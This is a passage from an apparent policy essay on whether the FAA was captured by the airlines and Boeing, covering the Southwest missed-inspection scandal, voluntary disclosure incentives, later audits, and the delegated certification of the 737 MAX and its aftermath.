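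Agencies also seem to respond more to some kinds of comment than others. *When Will They Listen?* reports that on rules with a large economic impact, agencies made changes on 42 per cent of the issues that commenters raised. They made changes more than half the time when commenters asked only for clearer wording, and significantly less often when comments concerned substance. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Are Agencies Responsive To Mass Comment Campaigns?* describes about 1,000 campaigns of identical or nearly identical letters on 21 proposed environmental rules. The agency acknowledged most comments, but the campaigns did not change the substance of the final rules. An agency that wants evidence has good reason to treat 10,000 copies of a letter as one argument, but this also means that the public cannot make up for a lack of technical expertise by sending more copies.

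### Persuasion or a shared outlook

If good evidence persuaded the FAA official, the same evidence should have persuaded her whoever sent it. Kinnard (2026) made a similar comparison for comments that members of Congress sent to the SEC on rules proposed from 2010 to 2022. The SEC was no more responsive to committee chairs and members of the majority party than to other members, but it responded more to higher-quality comments. Kinnard measured responsiveness by citations in the final rules, but Love's study shows that comments are often cited without any change to the rule. A stronger test for the FAA would compare how it acted on equally good submissions from airlines, pilots' unions and passenger groups. The agency could also remove senders' names before its engineers read the submissions, although the content would sometimes reveal who sent them.

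A regulator's standards of proof can also suggest that dependence on industry has shaped her judgement. If she accepts three years of records as grounds for inspecting an engine part less often but demands ten years before she will require more inspections, she is probably not just following the evidence. She might have a good reason for the difference, such as a risk that mechanics will damage the part each time they open the engine, but she should be able to state it and support it with data.

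Her response to new evidence may be more revealing. She could approve the longer interval on condition that mechanics find no more than two cracks in every thousand inspections. If they find six and she restores the old interval, she was following the evidence. If she accepts without checking the airline's assurance that the extra cracks were a fluke, she has probably adopted its outlook. The economist Raghuram Rajan gave the Federal Reserve similarly unwelcome evidence in 2005, when he argued at its main policy conference that financial liberalisation was making the financial system less stable. Kwak recounts that senior figures criticised him strongly and that policy did not change. One rejected warning proves little, because experts disagreed at the time, but a regulator that repeatedly dismisses such warnings while accepting weaker evidence from the industry would be hard to defend.

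Engineers with no ties to the airline could also review the file. If they independently reached the same conclusion, the official's sympathies would matter much less. Such reviewers may be hard to find, since an industry can also influence outside experts. Carpenter and Moss, in *New Conceptions of Capture* (2014), describe the economist Luigi Zingales's argument that an industry gives scholars incentives to favour its perspective, and so indirectly influences the regulators who rely on their judgement.

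## The Federal Aviation Administration and the airlines

FAA inspectors make the same kind of decisions about real airlines as the official in the earlier, invented examples. Before an airline can carry passengers, it must get an operating certificate from the agency by showing that its aircraft, crews, manuals and maintenance meet federal rules.

A large airline has its own FAA office, called a certificate management office, where a principal maintenance inspector leads the oversight of the airline's maintenance. The inspectors visit hangars, read records and deal with many of the same managers for years. When the FAA learns of a dangerous fault in a type of aircraft, it issues an airworthiness directive, an order to inspect or repair every affected aircraft. An airline that misses the deadline must ground the aircraft until it has done the work.

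An inspector who confirms a violation recommends a response, and managers review it. *Aviation Safety* (2020), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, describes three levels of response. A compliance action is counselling, training or a change of procedure. An administrative action is a warning letter or a letter of correction. Legal enforcement, handled by the agency's lawyers, can mean a fine or the loss of a certificate. In February 2026, for example, the FAA (2026) proposed a $2,839,900 fine against a repair company it accused of knowingly using expired glues, paints and other products on five Frontier Airlines aircraft.

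### Promoting aviation and policing it

The Federal Aviation Act of 1958 gave the agency two duties, to keep flying safe and to promote civil aviation. Making flying safer often helps promote it, because people who fear crashes are less likely to fly. The duties conflict when a safety measure would slow an airline's growth.

A crash at ValuJet, a low-cost airline that had expanded very quickly, brought the conflict to public attention. On 11 May 1996 one of its aircraft caught fire and crashed into the Florida Everglades, killing all 110 people on board. A maintenance contractor had sent old oxygen generators, which become extremely hot when activated, as cargo without making them safe. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, blamed the contractor, the airline for supervising it badly, and the FAA for not requiring smoke detectors and fire suppression in that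 type of cargo hold. FAA staff had suggested in February that the agency reconsider ValuJet's fitness to fly, but the FAA did not ground the airline until June.

That October Congress removed promotion from the FAA's duties and made safety its highest priority. But the law still directed the agency to encourage and develop civil aviation, and the legislators who negotiated the final text said they wanted to correct a public perception, not to change how the agency worked.

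### The missed inspections at Southwest

In 1988 an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 lost a large part of its fuselage at 24,000 feet, and one person died. The FAA later ordered airlines to check older 737s for fuselage cracks every 4,500 flights once an aircraft had made 35,000. On 14 March 2007 Southwest Airlines discovered that 46 of its aircraft were overdue for this check. Scovel, the inspector general of the Department of Transportation, which includes the FAA, investigated what followed and reported on it in *Review of FAA's Safety Oversight of Airlines* (2008).

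Southwest told the FAA's principal maintenance inspector, Douglas Gawadzinski, the next day. He should have made sure the airline grounded the aircraft, but he encouraged it to use the voluntary disclosure programme, which spares an airline any penalty if it reports its own violation, stops it and corrects the cause. Southwest filed its report on 19 March and stated that the violation had ceased, but the aircraft kept flying. They carried about 145,000 passengers on 1,451 flights in the eight days after the first notice, and several landed at airports where mechanics could have inspected them. When Southwest finally inspected the aircraft, it found cracks in five.

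The case became public because two FAA inspectors, Bobby Boutris and Douglas Peters, objected. Boutris testified to the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee (*Critical Lapses in Federal Aviation Administration Safety Oversight of Airlines*, 2008) that in 2003 he found Southwest's records on engine directives in disorder. He wanted to open a formal investigation, but Gawadzinski allowed only a milder letter of concern. Boutris found similar problems in 2006, and Gawadzinski again refused an investigation.

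In early 2007 Gawadzinski assigned Boutris to inspect the airline's system for tracking airworthiness directives. Southwest managers asked for a different inspector, but Michael Mills, who ran the FAA office, kept Boutris on the job. In February Boutris warned the airline that he would also check individual aircraft records. He was due to begin on 15 March, the day Southwest reported the aircraft that were overdue for inspection, and he believes the airline searched its records because it knew he was coming.

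On 20 March Southwest disclosed that another 70 aircraft were more than a year late for a check on the rudder's backup hydraulic system. They too kept flying, for another ten days. The manager who handled these disclosures for Southwest had been an FAA inspector under Gawadzinski, and Scovel found that the manager had moved from the FAA to Southwest in two weeks.

Boutris learned about the overdue fuselage checks after he saw mechanics repairing a cracked aircraft in Chicago on 22 March. He told Mills, who asked his superiors for an investigation. In April an internal review found that Gawadzinski had been complicit, and in May the FAA removed him and Mills from their posts. It also took Boutris off oversight for five months because of an anonymous complaint, which Scovel describes as vague and never substantiated. According to Mills, Gawadzinski had indicated that the complaint came from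 a Southwest representative. Peters testified that the new acting manager mentioned Peters's job and his wife's, and said he would hate to see Peters jeopardise both careers to bring down "a couple of losers". Gawadzinski, who admitted letting the aircraft fly, moved to the FAA office that oversees American Airlines.

In August 2007 Boutris and Peters took their evidence to the Office of Special Counsel, the federal agency that handles whistleblowers' disclosures. Peters had already contacted congressional staff. The FAA began enforcement against Southwest in November, seven months after its own review confirmed the facts.

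At the hearing, committee chairman Jim Oberstar said he had been astonished to read on the FAA's website that its customers were the people and companies requesting its services. The wording reflected a Customer Service Initiative the agency had announced in 2003, seven years after Congress told it to stop promoting aviation. Boutris said that airlines constantly reminded inspectors who the customer was. He testified that Southwest managers had asked him to make a violation go away and told him they could have him removed with a phone call. Scovel judged that the customer policy had done widespread though unintended damage to oversight.

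### The penalty and the reforms

In March 2008 the FAA proposed to fine Southwest $10.2 million, which The Salt Lake Tribune reported was the largest penalty the agency had ever sought from an airline. Southwest settled a year later for $7.5 million and agreed to a list of safety improvements. The FAA also audited other airlines' compliance with directives, and several had to ground aircraft, as the Senate Commerce Committee's *Aviation Safety Oversight Hearing* (2008) records.

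Scovel made eight recommendations, and the FAA accepted six. Among other changes, a manager would have to approve each voluntary disclosure, and headquarters would track overdue inspections. The agency also agreed to bar former inspectors for two years from representing an airline they had inspected, and it completed that rule in 2011.

The FAA declined to rotate supervisors between airlines, arguing that regular moves would be hard on families and too expensive. It estimated that rotating only the principal inspectors would cost $12 million a year, while rotating all flight inspectors would cost $129.3 million. It also offered an internal reporting system instead of an independent office to investigate employees' safety concerns, and Scovel called that response unacceptable. Congress required an independent office in 2012. The FAA's *Annual Report to Congress* (2022) describes the resulting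 programme, which takes disclosures from both agency and industry employees.

### Was the Southwest office captured?

Carpenter and Moss's first standard requires an account of the public interest that an opponent could show to be wrong. A suitable one is that an aircraft overdue for a crack inspection should not carry passengers until mechanics have inspected it. Southwest disputed this by citing Boeing's opinion that the flights had been safe. The 1,451 flights averaged about 32 per aircraft, less than 1 per cent of the normal interval between inspections, so the extra eight days probably added little danger. But the account still holds, because some of the aircraft had been overdue for up to nine months, about one in nine turned out to have cracks, and nobody knew which ones while they were flying.

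The local office easily meets the second standard, a repeated shift towards the industry's interest. Southwest had violated four directives a total of eight times since December 2006, and the FAA kept accepting its disclosures without making sure that the airline had corrected the cause. The evidence about the whole agency is weaker. An earlier audit had found that inspectors at several airlines failed to complete 26 per cent of planned inspections, but a shortage of inspectors could also explain this.

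The evidence for the third standard, the industry's intent and effective action, is incomplete. Southwest tried to choose its inspector, put a former FAA employee in charge of dealing with his old office, and reported that a violation had ended when it had not. All of this helped the airline keep its schedule. However, nobody showed that Gawadzinski received anything in return, or that airlines had asked for the customer policy, which the FAA adopted itself. Much of the testimony about pressure comes from one inspector in a bitterly divided office.

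The FAA's safety chief, Nicholas Sabatini, gave a narrower explanation, blaming Southwest and one supervisor, Gawadzinski, according to Government Executive's *Officials blast FAA relationship with airlines* (2008). That does not explain why managers above Gawadzinski failed to act on years of warnings, or why nobody had reviewed Southwest's system for complying with directives since 1999. The record supports a finding of corrosive capture in the FAA office overseeing Southwest, and that regional managers tolerated it. It does not establish that airlines had captured the FAA as a whole.

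### Fewer penalties, more disclosure

The FAA kept voluntary disclosure after the scandal for good reason. Airline accidents are so rare that an agency learns very little by waiting for them, and airlines know about thousands of small errors that inspectors would never see. McCarty's model of self-regulation also supports the policy, because in the model a firm looks less hard for problems if the regulator will use the results against it.

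The incentive is easy to calculate. Let R be the cost of correcting a violation promptly, F the fine and p the chance that the FAA discovers a violation the airline has hidden. Assume that an airline which stays silent pays for the correction only if the agency catches it. Without an amnesty, disclosure costs R + F and silence costs p(R + F), so silence is always cheaper. With an amnesty, disclosure costs only R, and the airline gains by reporting if

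R < p(R + F).

If the correction costs $1 million and the fine is $10 million, an airline can expect to save money by disclosing when the chance of discovery is above 9 per cent. The amnesty therefore works only if inspectors keep looking. Southwest reported on the day Boutris was due to start, which fits this reasoning but does not prove his suspicion.

Strict supervision can also discourage disclosure. If the airline must ground aircraft immediately, R might rise to $3 million, and disclosure would pay only if the chance of discovery exceeded 23 per cent. An official who wants more reports therefore has a reason to let the aircraft keep flying, but the public then gets the information without the protection that grounding would provide.

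An amnesty can also make people less careful. Boutris described mechanics at Southwest who fitted the wrong model's wheels and tyres to an aircraft on three occasions. Each time, the FAA accepted the mechanic's report under a similar programme for employees. Boutris thought accepting the first report was reasonable, but could not see how the second and third had helped safety.

In 2015 the FAA extended the cooperative approach to violations it discovers itself. Under what it now calls the Compliance Program, inspectors generally use counselling or training if the airline is willing and able to comply and has not been reckless or broken a rule deliberately. GAO found that administrative actions such as warning letters fell from over 6,000 in fiscal year 2012 to under 2,000 in 2019, while legal enforcement fell only slightly. Officials in six of the seven field offices GAO interviewed said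 it was easier to get cooperation under the new policy.

Warnings could have dropped because airlines were correcting problems sooner or because inspectors had become too lenient. The FAA could not say which had happened. Only three of the eight offices concerned had begun to evaluate the policy, and three others had no plans to.

### Southwest again, and other airlines

The inspector general's office (DOT OIG) reviewed Southwest again after its hotline received a complaint in early 2018 and an engine failure killed a passenger that April. DOT OIG's *FAA Has Not Effectively Overseen Southwest Airlines' Systems for Managing Safety Risks* (2020) describes two long-running violations.

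A loaded aircraft's weight and balance affect how it takes off and lands. Between March 2018 and July 2019, FAA data showed more than 4,000 cases in which the figures given to Southwest's pilots were wrong by 300 pounds or more. Southwest's own analysis treated errors below 1,500 pounds as harmless, and the FAA used that number as the threshold for reporting violations. Errors above that threshold still occurred 7 to 24 times a month, and the worst was nearly 7,000 pounds. The FAA closed its investigation without a penalty.

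Southwest bought 88 used aircraft, mostly from foreign airlines. Checking such an aircraft normally takes three to four weeks, but representatives working on the FAA's behalf approved 71 of the 88 on the same day as the repair station's inspection, relying on summaries from the airline. A later search of the records found 360 previously unknown major repairs. By October 2019 Southwest had physically inspected 39 of the aircraft and found undocumented, improper or unverifiable repairs on 24, which had already made more than 150,000 flights. The FAA let the 49 aircraft that had not yet been inspected continue flying.

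In both cases officials accepted the airline's judgement that the risk was low. This dependence on industry's information went further than McCarty's argument for deference would allow, because the FAA already had a rule and enough expertise to apply it, but let the airline's assessment override the rule. FAA staff also told the auditors that Southwest went straight to headquarters when it disagreed with the local office.

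The FAA did somewhat better than in 2007. It replaced the office's leaders in 2019, and its director of audit and evaluation pressed for immediate action on the used aircraft. Southwest told Fox News that it "adamantly" disagreed with the report's references to its safety culture.

Recent audits of other airlines point more towards weak management and too few inspectors. In July 2025 DOT OIG reported that the FAA had left a problem with maintenance practices at SkyWest, a regional airline, unresolved for over four years. Leaders of the local FAA office were telling inspectors to handle violations with a method that was not in the agency's guidance. Behm told Congress in *Oversight of Department of Transportation Programs and Activities* (2026) that a third of the inspector posts at the FAA's United Airlines office were vacant. The Independent's *US audit finds gaps in the FAA's oversight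 of United Airlines maintenance* reported that FAA inspectors sometimes worked by video when they should have waited until they could visit in person.

None of this shows that United caused the shortage, and the airline says it has long wanted the FAA to have more resources. But United's reluctance to share safety data may have hampered oversight. AirlineGeeks' *Watchdog Faults FAA's Oversight of United's Maintenance Practices* attributes inspectors' difficulty in getting the data partly to that reluctance and partly to the inspectors' lack of training. Auditors tend to go where they expect trouble, so their reports cannot show how well the FAA oversees a typical airline.

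### What the safety record can show

If the airlines have captured the FAA, the fact that flying became so safe needs an explanation. In 1996, the ValuJet crash and the crash of a TWA flight off Long Island together killed 340 people. Between a crash near Buffalo in February 2009 and the end of 2024, accidents on US scheduled passenger airlines killed two passengers, one in 2018 and one in 2019.

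On 29 January 2025 a regional jet flying for American Airlines collided with an army helicopter near Washington. All 64 people on the jet died, 60 of them passengers, as did the three soldiers in the helicopter. If the airlines carried an average of 700 million passengers a year after the Buffalo crash, somewhat fewer than in 2007, the record up to and including the collision is about one passenger death for every 180 million journeys. The starting date matters a good deal. Including the 45 passengers who died near Buffalo changes the figure to one in about 105 million, which is still extremely low. (These figures leave out cargo flights, such as the UPS aircraft that crashed in Louisville in November 2025.)

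The Washington collision was a failure of the FAA, but it is poor evidence of capture by airlines, because the agency runs air traffic control itself and no airline stood to gain from its failure to act. Investigators found over 15,000 occasions between October 2021 and December 2024 when a helicopter and an airliner near the airport came within one nautical mile of each other horizontally and 400 feet vertically. The FAA had the data and did not act on the danger.

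The long fall in deaths makes strong capture of airline oversight hard to believe. It is much less useful for judging weak capture, because airlines have their own reasons to avoid crashes. ValuJet lost months of business after the Everglades crash and soon gave up its name. Better engines, collision warnings and pilot training have also saved lives, and they were adopted partly because regulators required them and partly because airlines and manufacturers wanted them.

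Death counts also cannot reveal a moderate increase in a very small risk. Suppose poor maintenance would cause a fatal crash once every 20 years on average under strict oversight and once every 10 years under lenient oversight. The chance of a decade without such a crash would be 61 per cent under strict oversight and 37 per cent under lenient oversight. Ten years without a crash would therefore be weak evidence of which kind of oversight was in place, even though the risk is twice as high under lenient oversight.

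The fear of a crash did not stop Southwest from flying aircraft that were overdue for inspection for eight days, even though it had as much to lose from a fuselage failure as any airline.

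## The Federal Aviation Administration and Boeing

Reviewing a new aircraft is harder than checking an airline's maintenance records against deadlines, because engineers have to judge a design that thousands of people have worked on for years. The FAA does not employ enough engineers to do this alone, so it delegates much of the work to the manufacturer's own employees, who make findings in the agency's name. The FAA relied heavily on delegation when it approved the Boeing 737 MAX, two of which crashed within five months and killed 346 people.

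### How Boeing's employees came to act for the FAA

A new aircraft needs three kinds of approval. A type certificate confirms that the design meets the safety regulations, and a production certificate confirms that the factory can build to that design repeatedly. Each finished aircraft then needs an airworthiness certificate, which confirms that it matches the approved design and is safe to fly. If a company modifies an existing model, it can apply to amend the old type certificate instead of applying for a new one. Boeing did this with the MAX, the twelfth derivative of an aircraft that the FAA first certified in 1967.

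The FAA has delegated some of its certification work for more than 50 years, as have aviation authorities in other countries. It used to appoint individual engineers, some Boeing employees and some independent consultants, who each dealt regularly with a contact at the agency. In 2005 it created a programme called Organization Designation Authorization, which was fully running by 2009. The FAA now authorises a company, which selects and manages the employees who act for the agency.

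Boeing had about 1,500 of these designees when it developed the MAX. Boeing paid their salaries, and its managers and advisers handled most of their communication with the FAA's engineers. A former Boeing safety engineer who had worked under both systems told a newspaper that designees used to know they would lose their livelihoods if they did not decide as the FAA would. The engineer thought this check had disappeared.

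The House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) gives the fullest account of how the FAA delegated certification work to Boeing. The committee's Democratic staff wrote it after an 18-month investigation. The FAA had meant to delegate the review of well-understood, low-risk designs and to review new or safety-critical ones itself. In 2013 it delegated 28 of the 87 certification tasks on the MAX to Boeing. By November 2016, four months before the FAA approved the aircraft, it had delegated 79 of 91.

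Industry had helped expand delegation. In 2012 Congress told the FAA to work with companies on problems in its certification process, and the agency set up a committee to make recommendations. Its co-chairs were Ali Bahrami, who ran the FAA directorate responsible for large aircraft, and a Boeing employee who worked on the company's delegation programme. The FAA drew on the committee's advice when it decided to expand delegation. In February 2017 three unions that represented FAA staff objected to a reorganisation that grew out of this work. They said it would reduce engineers' involvement in certification oversight by 60 per cent, and warned against assuming that a company under heavy financial pressure would always judge its own designs correctly.

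Congress went further in October 2018, less than a month before the first MAX crash. The FAA Reauthorization Act required the agency to delegate fully every function listed in a company's approved manual, unless an inspection or investigation gave it a safety reason not to. The act also created an office to make delegation more consistent and a panel of experts to review the programme. According to POGO's *Corrupted Oversight*, Congress wanted to cut government costs and speed up approvals. The act cannot explain the FAA's decision to certify the MAX 19 months earlier, but it shows that legislators wanted more delegation.

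### A new system described as an old one

Boeing developed the 737 MAX to compete with the Airbus A320neo. It wanted airlines to be able to move pilots from the previous 737 without simulator training, and in December 2011 it promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required such training. Southwest eventually had 200 of the aircraft on order and options on 191 more. An FAA requirement for simulator training could therefore have cost Boeing at least $200 million in discounts to Southwest, or at least $391 million if the airline exercised all its options.

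The MAX's engines were larger than its predecessor's and mounted in a different position, which made the aircraft less stable in some conditions. To correct this, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser on the tail. MCAS used only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle at which the wing meets the air. If that sensor gave a false reading, MCAS could push the nose down repeatedly when nothing was wrong.

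In November 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than 10 seconds to respond to a false activation and described the result as "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes that pilots will respond within four seconds. This finding appeared in at least six internal Boeing documents between 2015 and 2018, and at least four designees knew about it. The House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee found no evidence that anyone told the FAA, although no rule required Boeing to do so.

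In June 2013 Boeing employees discussed how to describe MCAS. According to the minutes, presenting it as a new function might have "a greater certification and training impact", so outside the company they would call it an addition to an existing system, Speed Trim. A designee agreed. Boeing told the committee in 2020 that the team had simply decided to keep using the name MCAS, but in the minutes employees separated what they would call it internally from what they would tell outsiders.

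Boeing did not classify MCAS as safety-critical, a classification that would have brought closer scrutiny, and the FAA did not correct this. *Watchdog highlights ‘weaknesses’ in FAA oversight, urges further reform* (Gates, 2021) quotes the inspector general's explanation that the agency relied on the manufacturer to identify significant changes to an older model. Because Boeing did not identify MCAS as significant, the FAA did not concentrate on it. The agency had at first reserved the right to review MCAS itself, but Insurance Journal (2020) reports that the FAA handed final approval back to Boeing late in the process.

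On 30 March 2016 two senior Boeing managers approved a redesign that let MCAS move the stabiliser further at low speed. Hours later Boeing asked the FAA to remove references to MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not know about the redesign. It is unclear whether Boeing coordinated the approval and the request. The chief project engineer who approved the redesign later said he had not known that MCAS depended on a single sensor.

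The FAA's test pilots knew in the summer of 2016 that MCAS had changed, and Boeing mentioned the change in briefings while playing down its importance. But the FAA's safety engineers did not know. The Columbian reports that the inspector general blamed this on poor communication within the agency and between the agency and Boeing.

Boeing's designees had raised the right questions about MCAS. In 2015, one asked whether a single faulty sensor could activate it. In June 2016, after MCAS worked against the pilot on a test flight, a designee raised concerns about repeated activation and false sensor readings. Colleagues explained the concerns away, and the FAA never heard about them. Boeing also did not repeat its failure analysis after making MCAS more powerful.

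The FAA certified the MAX in March 2017. It had provisionally agreed that pilots could train for the plane on a computer, and it estimated that the course would take about two hours.

### The months between the crashes

On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air MAX crashed into the sea off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. A faulty sensor had triggered MCAS, which pushed the nose down more than 20 times while the pilots fought to regain control. The FAA mentioned MCAS in a draft emergency directive to airlines but deleted the reference before issuing the directive.

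In December the FAA estimated that if MCAS was not corrected, the MAX fleet could have 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, killing more than 2,900 people. The estimate covered decades, and the fleet was still small, so the risk was much lower over the few months Boeing needed for new software. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying and said it did not have the data to justify grounding them.

On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 people on board. A false sensor reading had again triggered MCAS. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later, after China, the European Union and Canada had done so. Those authorities acted sooner to protect passengers, but they also had less at stake, since none of them oversaw Boeing and the European Union is home to Airbus.

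An alert meant to warn pilots when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagree did not work on more than 80 per cent of MAX aircraft, although the approved design included it. Boeing discovered the fault in August 2017 and, with a designee's consent, planned to fix it in 2020. It kept delivering aircraft with the fault and told neither airlines nor the FAA until after the Lion Air crash. The House committee found in 2020 that the FAA had still done nothing to hold Boeing accountable. The committee's chair, DeFazio, and the chair of its aviation subcommittee, Larsen, later asked the inspector general to review what they called the agency's refusal to exercise proper oversight.

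### Managers who overruled their engineers

The House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee blamed the crashes partly on "regulatory capture". Its most direct evidence is that FAA managers overruled the agency's own specialists and sided with Boeing in disputes over rudder cable protection on the MAX and lightning protection on the larger 787. The FAA also excused Boeing from fitting the MAX with a modern system that helps pilots prioritise warnings, after Boeing argued that it would be impractical and expensive. Every other Boeing airliner has one, and it might have reduced the pilots' confusion in both crashes.

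A staff survey suggests that such disputes were common. Between October 2019 and February 2020 a contractor, the MITRE Corporation, surveyed all 7,147 employees of the FAA's aviation safety organisation. In the service that certifies aircraft, 56 per cent of respondents thought external pressure, for example from industry, interfered with safety decisions. One FAA employee compared meetings with Boeing to bringing toy guns to a knife fight. Across the whole organisation, 49 per cent of respondents believed safety concerns would not be addressed, and 34 per cent gave fear of retribution as a reason colleagues did not report them.

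Only a quarter of the staff responded to the survey, and those with grievances may have been more likely to do so. It also took place after both crashes, when many employees had reason to look back critically. Still, 71 per cent said their immediate manager supported safety. The complaints were mainly about senior leaders, which fits the cases in which managers overruled engineers. The Seattle Times' *FAA’s ‘cozy’ relationship with Boeing at issue again after Alaska Air blowout* reports that many FAA employees said companies would take a dispute to the agency's leaders or to Congress if staff seemed to be in the way.

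In an internal survey in November 2016, 39 per cent of the Boeing designees who responded said they had perceived "undue pressure", and 29 per cent said they worried about the consequences of reporting it.

Critics also point to officials who moved between the FAA and the industry. Bahrami left the agency in 2013 for the Aerospace Industries Association, a lobby group that Boeing helps to fund and that supports delegation. He returned in 2017 as the FAA's head of aviation safety. A former FAA engineer accused him of pursuing "abdication" to Boeing in his earlier FAA post. In December 2019 Bahrami told investigators that he was unfamiliar with the details of the estimate of 15 more crashes and could not recall discussing the MAX with Boeing between the two accidents. Emails show that he and a senior Boeing official arranged a call about Lion Air in January 2019.

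POGO treats careers like Bahrami's as a sign of capture. But he was working for the lobby group while the FAA handed most of the MAX tasks to Boeing, so he cannot have made those decisions. He had helped to recommend wider delegation before he left the FAA, but he may well have believed in it, and no evidence shows that the prospect of a job influenced him.

### Capture, deception or too few engineers

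The Department of Transportation's inspector general concluded in 2021 that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established certification process. If so, the officials who approved the 737 MAX did not make exceptions for Boeing, and the fault lay largely in the rules and in the information Boeing left out. The inspector general found that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS, the plane's new flight-control software, until after the first crash. He also found that FAA guidance did not adequately cover new technology in old models, and that the Boeing employees who did certification work for the FAA were not independent enough.

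Deception explains much of the FAA's approval of MCAS. In January 2021 Boeing settled a criminal charge of conspiring to defraud the United States and admitted that two of its technical pilots had misled the FAA about the software. A jury acquitted one of them, Mark Forkner, in 2022. The FAA official who agreed to remove MCAS from a manual had not been captured. She agreed because she believed the system worked only in rare, extreme conditions, and she might have refused if she had known about the redesign.

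The FAA did not find out for itself because it had too few staff overseeing Boeing. An international team that reviewed the certification counted 45 employees in the responsible FAA office, including 24 engineers, of whom only six were senior. Other official counts of the office's staff were 42 and 47. If the 24 engineers had each spent 1,600 hours a year only supervising designees, each of Boeing's 1,500 designees would have received about half an hour of supervision a week. The engineers also had their own certification work, and each Boeing programme had only two technical staff, some of them new to the job.

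Congress shares responsibility for the FAA's reliance on delegation because it authorised the practice and pressed the agency to use it more. But it did not tell the FAA to give up the review of MCAS, or to let manufacturers decide which changes were significant. Congress's enthusiasm for delegation is also not entirely separate from industry influence. Boeing spends millions of dollars a year on lobbying, including $3.9 million in the second quarter of 2019, although these totals do not show that lobbying secured any particular provision.

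Deception explains the FAA's conduct much less well after the Lion Air crash. By early 2019 the agency knew that Boeing had concealed the faulty alert and had not reassessed MCAS after making it more powerful, yet it still let the MAX fly and did not penalise the company over the alert. The FAA had been lenient with Boeing before. In 2015 Boeing signed a settlement over earlier violations, some involving designees who had represented the company's interests instead of the FAA's. The Washington Post reported in 2019 that Boeing had failed to meet some of its obligations under the settlement and that the FAA had not imposed the further penalties available, which could have reached $24 million.

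Boeing also continued to influence the FAA after the crashes. The Senate Commerce Committee found that Boeing inappropriately influenced FAA simulator tests of how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure. The agency was running those tests to decide whether the MAX could fly again. Because the committee's Republican chairman ordered its investigation separately, the finding makes it harder to dismiss the House committee's criticism as partisan.

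A workable account of the public interest, for Carpenter and Moss's standards of proof, is that someone independent of Boeing should examine any new system that can overpower the pilots before passengers fly on a plane that has it. The FAA moved away from that standard as it delegated more of the MAX's certification work to Boeing, and Boeing's own minutes and emails show that the company deliberately sought less scrutiny. In March 2017 its chief technical pilot for the 737 wrote that Boeing would go "face to face with any regulator" who tried to require simulator training.

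This evidence supports a finding of corrosive capture among senior FAA managers who dealt with Boeing. It is stronger than the evidence about the local FAA office that oversaw Southwest, because it covers several aircraft programmes and involves the agency's leadership. Capture explains the overruling of engineers and the leniency after Lion Air better than it explains the original approval of MCAS, because the officials who made the key decisions in that case did not know what they were approving.

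### The defence of delegation

The travel blog View from the Wing (2026) argues for delegation because Boeing's engineers know the design, software and factory far better than an outside agency could, and the government would have to build a second Boeing to repeat their work. Based on official staff numbers, replacing 1,500 designees with government employees would make the FAA's Boeing office more than 30 times larger. Many of the recruits would have to come from Boeing. The blog also argues that Boeing has a strong incentive to get safety right, since its failures have cost it tens of billions of dollars.

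The argument resembles McCarty's case for deferring to a firm when the agency's own errors would do more harm. But delegation can make the agency's errors larger. The international reviewers thought FAA engineers might have lacked the technical insight to assess the MAX because they had been too little involved in the work. An agency that delegates more each year may have to keep doing so.

The FAA's need for Boeing's expertise does not justify every feature of the system. Under the older arrangement, Boeing engineers did much of the same work, but the FAA appointed them and they spoke regularly to its staff. The designees who worried about MCAS in 2015 and 2016 had the expertise the FAA lacked. If they had reported directly to the agency, it could have learned about the danger without hiring more engineers.

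Sources disagree about whether the FAA would have stopped MCAS if it had kept the review for itself. The House committee thought that fully informed specialists would probably have noticed that the system could overpower other controls. View from the Wing sees little reason to think that the FAA would have challenged Boeing's assumptions. After the Lion Air crash, the agency's engineers concluded that an independent reviewer could not have fully understood MCAS from Boeing's safety assessment. Keeping the review would therefore have helped only if the FAA had also demanded better information.

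### The 2020 law and the door plug

Congress tightened oversight of aircraft certification in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The act requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information, gives the FAA a role in approving individual designees, and requires the agency to prevent companies from interfering with the designees' work.

The FAA was slow to put the rules on interference into practice. According to DOT OIG's *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024), the agency did not issue its requirements until September 2022, and Boeing did not publish an approved manual until June 2023. The auditors reviewed 34 allegations of undue pressure that Boeing had reported. The FAA had closed 14 of them, after an average of 335 days, and the other 20 had been under review for an average of more than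 454 days.

In November 2019, the FAA took back the task of issuing airworthiness certificates for the MAX from Boeing's designees. In February 2022, it did the same for the 787 because of production defects. In August 2023, FAA officials who oversaw Boeing started a request to return this authority to them. The official who drafted it said the quality of Boeing's aircraft had steadily improved.

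The inspector general's auditors analysed the official's own data and found that the average number of problems per final inspection of a 737 had instead risen by 0.091 a month from December 2020 to July 2023, or nearly three over the whole period. The FAA had done only three final inspections of the 787 before making the request. The agency told the auditors that it had criteria for returning the authority but could not produce any. The managers responsible for the request regarded the final inspection as the point where designees were most likely to face undue pressure, but did not know that colleagues were investigating allegations of such pressure.

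Senior officials had not yet approved the request when, on 5 January 2024, a door plug blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX shortly after it left Portland, Oregon. A door plug is a panel that fills an unused emergency exit. Nobody died. Boeing had delivered the aircraft two months earlier. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, workers at Boeing's factory in Renton, Washington, had opened the plug to replace damaged rivets. A photograph taken after they closed it showed no retaining bolts in the three places that were visible.

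In June 2025 the National Transportation Safety Board blamed Boeing for failing to give its factory workers adequate training, guidance and oversight. It named the FAA's ineffective enforcement and audit planning as a contributing factor, because the agency had not made Boeing fix repeated problems with how workers removed parts and recorded the removals.

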